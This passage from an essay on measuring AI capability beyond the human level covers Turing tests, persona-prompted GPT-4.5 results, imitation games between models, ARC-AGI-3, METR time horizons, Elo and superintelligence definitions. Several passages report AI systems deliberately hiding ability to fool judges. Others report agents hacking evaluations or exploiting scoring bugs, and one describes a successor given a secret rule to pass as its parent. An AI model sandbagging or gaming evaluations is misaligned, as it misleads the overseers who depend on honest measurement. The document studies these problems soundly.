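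He also saw that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic. In one sample exchange, the witness is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the slip, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. Slowness and errors would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine.

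### Why the test has a ceiling

Suppose a judge asks both contestants a question that 5% of people can answer, and the machine answers it correctly with probability q. If only one contestant is right, the judge assumes that it is the machine. Otherwise the judge tosses a coin. For any q of at least 5%, the judge's chance of identifying the machine is:

½ + (q − 0.05) / 2

Suppose a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by asking both a question that only 5% of people can answer. If the machine always answers correctly, the judge identifies it 97.5% of the time. If it deliberately answers wrong 95% of the time, the judge does no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A much weaker machine that can answer only 5% of such questions does equally well without pretending.

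The same reasoning applies to whole conversations. If a machine's messages vary exactly as a person's do, even a perfect judge is right only half the time, and no machine can do better against such a judge. The test therefore measures capability only up to the level of the human contestant. Two machines above that level can both reach 50%, so the test cannot show which is more capable. A laboratory that used the test to choose between a system and its successor might even reject the successor because its greater ability revealed it to be a machine.

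### GPT-4.5 and the 73% result

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version of the test, in which each judge talked to one contestant for five minutes. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and real people were human 67% of the time. A judge in this version has nobody to compare the contestant with, and may assume that most contestants are human.

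Their next experiment, first released in 2025, had one human and one machine contestant in every game. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human contestant. The judge chatted with both contestants on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

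All the language models received a prompt explaining the test and giving some background, such as recent news. Some also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

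| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's rate, from 36% to 73%, without making the model any more intelligent, so the higher rate does not show that it had gone beyond the human level. The human contestants got no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

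A rate above 50% means that the machine fits the judges' idea of a person better than the real person does. Anyone who reversed all the judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so the judges were responding to a real difference but misreading it. One could therefore say that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two real people might also win most of the time. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but the 23 points above 50% are still not evidence of intelligence.

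The judges' methods support this reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Judges were most often right when they picked a contestant as human for not knowing something. In UC San Diego's statement *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

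### Tests in 2026

Bergen also remarked that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how, since they needed people to write the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help by describing their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking it to write the prompt. The model wrote that the aim was to seem like a credible ordinary person, not to appear intelligent or helpful. It also advised against understanding everything too quickly, so it had arrived at Turing's tactic of hiding ability.

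The researchers ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected judges to spot the model, because training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. Instead, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, judges who are right about two thirds of the time could also have produced this result. The judges' mistakes are more informative than the totals, because in 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person and were right only twice.

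A judge may fail to identify the machine because its messages match a person's, or because the judge misses a difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model, and tried to tell which was which. On a scale where 0 means guessing, human judges scored 1.1 to 1.4 against GPT-4's answers but only 0.3 to 0.8 against GPT-5's. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored about 2 on the same task.

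People missed differences that a statistical model could detect. Using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, the model could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. These features are weak evidence of who understood the stories better. A machine that fools people can therefore fail against a better judge because it uses too much punctuation. Failing for that reason isn't a sign of low intelligence, just as passing isn't a sign of superhuman intelligence.

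Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, people could still tell human from machine with 73% accuracy.

### Long tests with expert judges

Defenders of the test can reply that five minutes of small talk is a poor version of it. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it. In his example, the examiner asks a poet why "a summer's day" could not be "a spring day", hears that it would not scan, and then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. A contestant without real understanding would struggle to keep answering such questions well.

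A short Turing test can't rule out serious weaknesses. A machine that would fail 30% of a judge's questions still has about a 6% chance of surviving eight independent questions, even if the judge would notice every failure. If it survives 300 such questions, we can be fairly confident that it would fail fewer than 1 in 100. A long test can therefore set a lower bound on the machine's ability, showing that it is at least as good as the human contestant at whatever the judge probes. This bound does not depend on how the machine works, and the test, unlike a fixed benchmark, lets the judge choose new questions in response to earlier answers.

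Expert judges make the bound more informative. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The choice of human contestant matters as much as the choice of judge. A machine questioned by a mathematician has to hide any ability in advanced mathematics if the other contestant is an ordinary adult, but has to show that ability if the other contestant is also a mathematician. Organisers can raise the ceiling further by letting a team of specialists answer together, but doing better than the team still would not help the machine pass.

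A lower bound at that level could matter a lot for recursive self-improvement, because the machines in Hall's community need only match human research scientists. If AI researchers questioned a machine and a colleague for weeks and could not tell them apart, that would be good evidence that the machine has the knowledge and reasoning Hall has in mind. It would be weaker evidence that the machine can do research, because a person may need months of experiments to show whether an idea was good.

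### Smith's objection

Warren Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence"*, argues that the Turing test is useless for developing AI because it is slow, cannot be automated, and has no meaning without human beings. Smith adds that it gives no numerical measure of intelligence, or even a way to tell which of two intelligences is greater.

Win rates rank machines, but the ranking supports Smith's point, because GPT-4o, a modern language model, scored 21% and ELIZA scored 23%. The complaint about automation is weaker than it was in 2006, since language models can now act as judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games into a fixed test for such judges. The quality of AI judges varies widely. GPT-5 judged better than people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but nine AI judges averaged only 45% accuracy on the spoken dialogues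 in *Human or Machine?*.

Smith proposes replacing the judge with two programs. A problem generator issues problems and keeps secret data about each, and a solution checker uses that data to score the answers. In a factoring test, for example, the secret data would be the two prime factors. A system's score is the total it has earned after a given time, so one that solves the same problems twice as fast scores about twice as much. Scores are not capped at human performance, so superhuman ability raises a system's score, whereas in the Turing test it would reveal that the system is a machine.

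The scheme only works for problems whose answers a program can check quickly, which rules out asking for a research plan or a persuasive letter. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of ranking. Smith calls one system more intelligent than another if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test in the chosen set and better on some. If each system wins on some tests, the ranking depends on how the tests are weighted, as it does in universal intelligence.

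### Brooks's two jobs

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that simple chatbots have done well on the Turing test, and proposes judging machines by two jobs instead. The first is a robot that looks after an elderly man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to recognise his visitors, follow his speech as he starts to lose words, and lift him safely. If he wets the bed and asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to agree.

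The second is a planner that designs a hospital's dialysis ward, including its layout, staffing and plans for when patients arrive late. Brooks asks us to imagine that nobody has designed such a ward before, so the planner cannot copy earlier ones. It must also explain its choices to people such as insurers.

These jobs test much more than conversation, and a machine has no reason to hide its skill in them. If it designs a ward that keeps patients safer than any human design could, it has done the job better. Brooks requires only that the machine do as well as a capable person, but one of his readers replied that people seldom design something well the first time, so a planner that did would count as superintelligent.

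Brooks admits that his tests have no simple metric, just as there is no single multiple-choice exam for a doctorate. People would have to keep challenging and evaluating the machines over many years. That makes the jobs convincing tests of a finished system, but too slow to guide a laboratory that builds a new one every few months.

### Letting any system be the standard

In March 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Mitropolsky proposed keeping Turing's game but removing the human beings. The idea came to him during a conversation with Santosh Vempala. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, lets any system, B, be both the judge and the one to imitate. Half the time, B talks to another copy of itself. The other half, it talks to a different system, A, which is pretending to be B. B then has to say which it was, and A counts as at least as intelligent if:

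B's chance of being right ≤ ½ + ε

Here ε is a small allowance chosen in advance. The reasoning is that if B cannot tell A from itself, A can do everything B can do, as far as B can check. A is strictly more intelligent than B if A can pass as B but B cannot pass as A.

The ordinary Turing test makes only the first of these comparisons, with people as B. The second is close to Turing's example of a man who pretends to be a machine and is given away by his arithmetic. If a machine can pass as a person but no person can pass as the machine, the machine ranks above people, and a successor can rank above that machine in the same way. The method is therefore not limited to human-level capability. The experimenter knows who was talking, so they can mark the judge's guess without understanding the conversations.

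Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, tried this on nine language models in 2,160 games. They scored each model by its average success rate over its games as imitator and as judge. The resulting ranking matched that of a leading benchmark index except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, although nobody had supplied any test questions. This is encouraging, but each model's score depends on which other models take part.

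Individual comparisons were less orderly. Claude Opus 4.6 never caught GPT-5.4 imitating it in 40 games, but recognised its own copies in 39 of 40. GPT-5.4 caught Claude's imitation in 39 of 40 games, but also rejected 32 of 39 copies of itself. Counting both kinds of game equally, Claude was right 49% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4 ranks strictly above Claude when ε is 0, but the two are equal when ε is 0.1.

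The judges also relied heavily on style. Claude caught the much smaller Qwen3 32B in 24 of 25 games. When the researchers told Claude to ignore style and identity and ask about substance, it caught Qwen in only 7 of 25. When they also told it to ask hard questions, it caught Qwen in 15. A weaker system can therefore pass if the judge's questions are too easy, and a capable system can fail because it writes differently.

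These comparisons, like contests between programs, are not always transitive. With ε at 0, A could pass as C in just under 60% of the cases where A could pass as B and B could pass as C. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the comparisons must be approximately transitive under certain conditions, but do not claim that present models meet them. One condition is that B, when acting as judge, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C and tests the imitation as C would.

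Secrets pose a deeper problem, because if all copies of B know a password, B can expose any imitator that doesn't, however intelligent. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which A may question a copy of B before the game to ask for the password. But a developer could give a successor a secret rule for calculating a different reply to every challenge, and the parent could not learn the rule from a few examples. If the successor could also pass as its parent, it would rank strictly higher even if it were no better at anything useful.

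Even without such tricks, a strict ranking does not show how large a gain is. A slightly more capable successor and a vastly more capable one can get the same result against their parent, since each has to imitate the parent exactly. Testing the two successors against each other may show which is more capable, but not by how much.

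## Tests that try to measure beyond the human level

Most ordinary benchmarks also stop distinguishing between systems near the human level because people make them, even though, unlike the Turing test, they give a machine no reason to hide its skill. Question writers mostly choose questions that somebody can answer. Experts supply the answer key, so a system loses marks when it corrects their mistakes, as in TASTE. Designers often set the top mark at what a capable person achieves, since that is the best performance they have on record.

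### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games that test how efficiently a system copes with something new. The games, which Chollet helped design, follow his earlier puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

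For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished by how few actions they took. If five finished, the third-best sets the baseline, h. A system that takes a actions then scores:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

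The foundation capped the ratio at 1.15 because a system might find a trick that finishes a 20-action level in 2, and that one result would distort the average. But the cap also hides real ability, since a system that needs only a third as many actions as the baseline scores 100%, the same as one that matches the baseline on every level. Because the baseline is a middling player among those who finished, even a perfect score is not evidence of superhuman capability, meaning the ability to outperform the best humans on a stated task.

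In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified. By contrast, scores on the first ARC-AGI test stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series.

The 100% run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, so the ranking of the two models depends on the code around them, called a harness. The foundation had seen larger effects in its early trials, when it hired researchers to write harnesses for a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The official leaderboard therefore gives every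 model the same short prompt and no tools. This makes the scores comparable but may understate what a model can do in the setup its developer uses.

### How to compute a time horizon

A test stays useful longer if its tasks take people anywhere from a few seconds to several days. METR uses such a range to estimate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

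For most tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals do the work and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, it counts as a 2-hour task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results. One can write the curve as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and b is larger when success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve that fits both results has b = 1 and H = 4 hours, since 1/(1 + 1/4) is 80% and 1/(1 + 16/4) is 20%. The agent's 80% horizon is 1 hour. A real estimate uses hundreds of results, which never lie exactly on the curve.

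The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

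The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) warns that horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between domains.

### Where the time horizon runs out

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026).

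For example, if b is 1 and a model completes 80% of tasks that take 16 hours, its horizon is 64 hours. If it completes 70%, its horizon is 37 hours. With about 30 tasks of that length, three more failures cut the estimate by about 40%. *How to game the METR plot* makes the same complaint about an earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time.

Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to spend days on each one to establish its length. The human times are also uncertain. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model.

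Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

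Defining the horizon as the length at which a model does no better than a person allows for the fact that people also fail more often at longer tasks, but it can give absurd results. Suppose a model's odds of success are eight times a person's on one-minute tasks, but fall faster as tasks get longer. If b is 0.5 higher for the model than for the person, the odds are equal at 64 minutes. If b is only 0.1 higher, they are equal at about a billion minutes, or two thousand years. This is how a post could have the title *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The number means only that the model's success rate was falling almost as fast as the human one.

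METR released a new suite on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of METR's own account of the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

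Checking the work is part of the difficulty. METR's reviewers look for cheating before they count a run as a success, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions runs on long tasks that seemed successful but in which the agent turned out to have hacked the evaluation. The open-ended tasks have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The limit on what human judges can assess is not yet a problem for this kind of work, because the models are still below it.

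Companies' records of their own work show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to apply a horizon from tidy, well-specified tasks to the research that would produce a successor, though it doesn't make METR's measurements wrong.

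Other test suites have also become saturated. On one that measures how well models answer without writing out their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored so close to the maximum that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

Even a suite with enough long tasks would leave out work that no person could do in any amount of time, because the scale measures tasks by how long they take people.

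### Ratings from contests

In a contest the top mark isn't fixed in advance, because a player only has to beat the others. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the best-known way of turning results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. After each game, A's rating changes to:

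new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is the actual score, and K sets how quickly ratings change. With a K of 20, the player with the expected score of 76% gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

These rating formulas don't require human players. If each new program scores 76% against the previous one, ratings rise by 200 points per generation. The ratings of AlphaZero's successors could in principle keep rising long after people can no longer beat them.

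In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so the scale, like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has no natural zero. If two groups of players never meet, one can add 1,000 points to every rating in one group and the ratings will still fit every result equally well. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 among human players, and the best chess programs are rated about 3,600 on lists compiled from games between programs. These two pools hardly ever play each other, so the gap of about 700 points has no clear meaning and can't be used to predict that Carlsen would score under 2%, though the programs would undoubtedly win.

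A laboratory that rates its systems by Elo still needs to keep old versions in the pool and look at individual results, because Elo ratings don't show cycles like those among the Core War champions.

A game can impose a ceiling on ratings. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so their ratings converge. Near-perfect chess programs also draw most of their games, unless organisers make them start from unbalanced positions.

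A referee who knows the rules can settle each chess game, but chatbot ratings often rely on people who see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for one. The rating formula still has no maximum, but voters can only judge answers they understand. If one answer contains a correct proof and the other a subtly wrong one, a voter who can't follow either will go by clarity, length or tone. A higher rating then measures how well a model pleases such voters, and a successor that is right more often may not be rated any higher.

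### Problems nobody has solved

An examiner can avoid the human maximum by setting problems that no person has solved. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists several recent AI successes. One is a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. An AI system also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine.

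A solution to an open problem shows that the system succeeded where everyone who had tried before it had failed. How impressive that is depends on who had tried. Mathematicians may have worked on one conjecture for fifty years and never returned to another after the paper it appeared in. Many of the flaws in Linux may have survived because nobody had looked at the right lines of code. Comparing systems with the best people requires a record of serious human attempts, which exists for famous problems but rarely for obscure ones.

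Open problems are a poor way to rank two systems. Most systems solve none, so they score zero however much they differ. Suppose two stronger systems each try 50 open problems of similar difficulty, and one solves a single problem while the other solves three. If the two were equally good, their four successes would still split at least that unevenly about 60% of the time. The examiner also needs to know how many problems each system tried and how much computing power it used. Laboratories tend to announce their successes, and the examiner can't calculate a success rate from those alone.

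Each problem can also be used only once, because later models may be trained on the published proof, and a test that includes the problem would then measure memory. Testers then need new problems, and the easier ones tend to be solved first, so the number of problems a laboratory solves could fall from one year to the next even as its systems improved.

Checking is straightforward when Lean can verify a proof or a program can show that a software flaw gives an attacker control. Checking a new theory in biology may take years of experiments.

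### Scores without a top mark

Unsolved problems are less wasteful as tests if partial progress counts. Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) is a good example. For two matrices with four rows and four columns, the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49 when applied twice. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, another of the systems on Genewein and colleagues' list, found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Anyone can confirm that this method works by multiplying out the formulas, and can see that it improves on Strassen's without knowing the lowest possible number of multiplications.

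The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Strassen saved 15 multiplications and AlphaEvolve saved one more, but nobody had found that further saving in 56 years. An open-ended score can therefore show which of two results is better without showing how much more ability it required.

Comparisons can also be based on money. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure of an agent's ability to optimise something, and illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on the same kind of hardware. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under 3 minutes in 2025.

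Comparing agents with people by expenditure means asking what each achieves for a given budget. The figures in this table are invented:

| Budget | Reduction in training time by agents | Reduction in training time by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| $10,000 | 14% | 14% |
| $100,000 | 15% | 30% |

On these figures, agents are the better choice for budgets below $10,000 and people are better above it. Someone who looked at only one row could call the agents superhuman based on the first or mediocre based on the last. METR's training test showed the same pattern, in which the agents levelled off and people did not.

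The budget at which people overtake the agents is a useful measure only while people still overtake them at some budget. If agents did better at every budget, the examiner would have only the raw training time. The examiner could still use it to compare a system with its successor, which is enough for recursive self-improvement. But training time cannot fall below zero, and gains may shrink because there is little time left to cut, even if the agents are still improving.

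Cheating is also harder to recognise when a test has no maximum score. METR reported in June 2025 that AI systems sometimes got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code. A score of 400% is obviously a fault on a test where people reach 80%, but a tenfold improvement on an open-ended task may be a discovery or a bug, and somebody has to read the code to find out. ARC-AGI-3 deals with this by capping the score, so it no longer measures anything above the cap.

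### Checks for self-contradiction

Some answers, such as forecasts for 2040, can't be marked right or wrong when a system gives them, but they can contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, was an early attempt to use such contradictions to find the mistakes of systems that people can no longer correct directly.

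Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100% but total 110%, so the errors in the two answers must add up to at least 10 percentage points, whatever the true probability is. A simple program can detect this inconsistency without knowing anything about the event.

The checks found faults even in a leading chess program that plays far better than people. It gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, such as a board and its mirror image. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, though a record can only stand or improve. A model acting as a judge granted one defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record.

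This kind of test isn't limited to the human level, because the examiner needs to know only how the questions are related. A parent system could use it to test a child system that knows far more than the parent. But consistency is a much weaker standard than truth. A forecaster who believed in astrology and reasoned carefully from it could pass every check. A system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen, although it fails if asked about each of three candidates when exactly one must win.

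Consistency checks are therefore better at rejecting a system than at ranking two that pass. They are also a poor target for training. The system that answered 60% and 50% can become consistent by lowering each answer five points, to 55% and 45%, without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

### What superintelligence would have to exceed

All these methods compare systems on particular tasks. Genewein and colleagues ask what it would mean for a system to be superhuman in general. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is not a superintelligence by this definition because it is superhuman in only one domain.

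People with better tools can solve harder problems, so the human level rises as tools improve. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence and use it, and no system could ever be said to surpass them. Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the comparison at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better than such groups and work perhaps ten times as fast.

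The definition is clear, but nobody can carry out the test. Each problem would take 20,000 experts ten years, or 200,000 person-years of work, and the experts would have to forget everything invented since 2010. At most, examiners can look for problems that a whole research field has already worked on for a decade, and those efforts were seldom well coordinated.

Genewein and colleagues take universal intelligence as their ideal measure, though they say their use of it is "not literal". Someone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest. They add that AIXI, the agent that sets the upper limit, is a learner, so the fair comparison is with a model's design and training method, judged by the average score over a whole lifetime of learning. To extrapolate from present systems, they recommend joining benchmarks together, as the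 Epoch Capabilities Index does, but the collection must still include some tasks that the strongest system fails.

The imagined contest with 20,000 experts combines several ways of exceeding people, which real systems often achieve separately. A system that designs bridges is superhuman in speed if it produces an ordinary engineer's design in an hour instead of a month, and superhuman in cost if the same design costs $10 instead of $100,000. It is superhuman in breadth if it can also handle drug trials and tax law, because no single person can do all three. It is superhuman in quality only if it designs a better bridge than any engineer could, such as one that carries the same load with less steel.

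Genewein and colleagues' definition requires quality, breadth and speed, but sets no limit on cost. They conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, with no improvement in the results. They also count a system that matches human experts in every field, without surpassing them in any, as a form of superintelligence between their two main levels. Such a system would qualify only because of its breadth.

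The tests differ in how they treat speed, cost and quality. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not the time a model spends thinking between them. Time horizons leave out both the agent's speed and its cost. A chess rating combines speed with quality, because both players have a clock, and comparisons by expenditure combine cost with quality. A headline that a system has "passed the human level" could refer to any of these measures. For a laboratory building a successor, fast, cheap work at the level of a competent researcher may be worth more than occasional work of superhuman quality.

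Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on human obsolescence, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They prefer the other definition, partly because this one may be much harder to meet, since people could use AI to amplify their abilities. But this one is easier to test because it doesn't require a human maximum or a group of experts with old technology. An examiner would give the same tasks to the system alone and to the system working with a team. If it scores 84 alone and 91 with the team, people still contribute something. If both scores are 84, either the people have nothing to add or the system cannot use their help well, and the examiner would have to find out which.

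## Whether acceleration depends on the unit of measurement

People who agree that each of a laboratory's systems is better than the last can still disagree about whether progress is speeding up. Showing that it is requires comparing the sizes of gains, and a scale that ranks systems correctly may not measure how far apart they are.

### What different scales support

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, based only on which mineral scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but diamond exceeds corundum in hardness by far more than corundum exceeds topaz. The numbers 8, 9 and 50 would rank them just as well.

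The Celsius scale has equal intervals, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C. This remains true in Fahrenheit, where both steps are 18 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale only marks the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68° and 50°. Length, money and computing operations have a true zero, so "twice as much" means the same in any unit.

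"Systems gained more this year than last year" is meaningful only on a scale with equal intervals. "Capability grew by 40%" also requires a true zero. A ranking of models supports neither claim. Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index are meant to have equal intervals but have no true zero. Training computation and time horizons have true zeros, but doubling a model's training computation doesn't necessarily double its capability.

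### One history in three units

Suppose a laboratory's best system scores zero on an index, x, and the score rises by 10 points a year. Two other researchers convert x into units of their own, y and z:

| Year | x | y = 2^(x/10) | z = 1/(100 − x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 80 | 256 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 90 | 512 | 0.1 |
| 9.9 | 99 | 955 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | infinite |

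Progress is linear when measured in x, doubles every year in y, and becomes infinite in z in year ten. In the laboratory, the system passes 100 on the index that year just as it passed 90, with nothing special happening. But z can't be used as a unit above 100, because it turns negative.

All three researchers agree on which of two systems is better and on when the laboratory first reached any given level. They also agree that a rival is two years behind if it reaches in year seven the level this laboratory reached in year five, because that lag is the same in every unit. They disagree about whether progress was steady, whether capability grew more in year nine than in year eight, and by what percentage it grew.

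### Chalmers, Thorstad and Turchin on growth

Chalmers's 2010 argument requires a measure of intelligence that does more than rank systems. Under his proportionality thesis, if people at level 100 can build a machine at level 110, that machine can build one at 121, and after 25 generations the level is above 1,000. Chalmers recognised that the argument would fail if returns diminished, as they do for Yampolskiy's self-optimising program.

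The same history can satisfy the proportionality thesis when measured in one unit and violate it when measured in another. In the table, the yearly gain in x is the same at every level. The yearly gain in y is proportional to the level already reached, as Chalmers requires, and the rate of gain in z is proportional to the square of the level. None of these patterns shows that earlier systems caused the later gains, because engineers working at a steady pace without help from AI could have produced the whole table.

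The philosopher David Thorstad objects that advocates of an intelligence explosion have given little reason to expect such growth to continue. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. By one estimate he cites, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess.

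In the chess example, how good the return looks depends on the unit. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 100 points to a program's Elo rating. Measured in Elo, the return looks poor, because each additional 100 points requires twice as much computing power. But each 100 points also multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so the odds grow almost in proportion to computing power. The evidence about chips is stronger, because researchers and transistors can be counted without a scale of intelligence. It bears directly on whether each improvement makes the next one harder, though only for chips.

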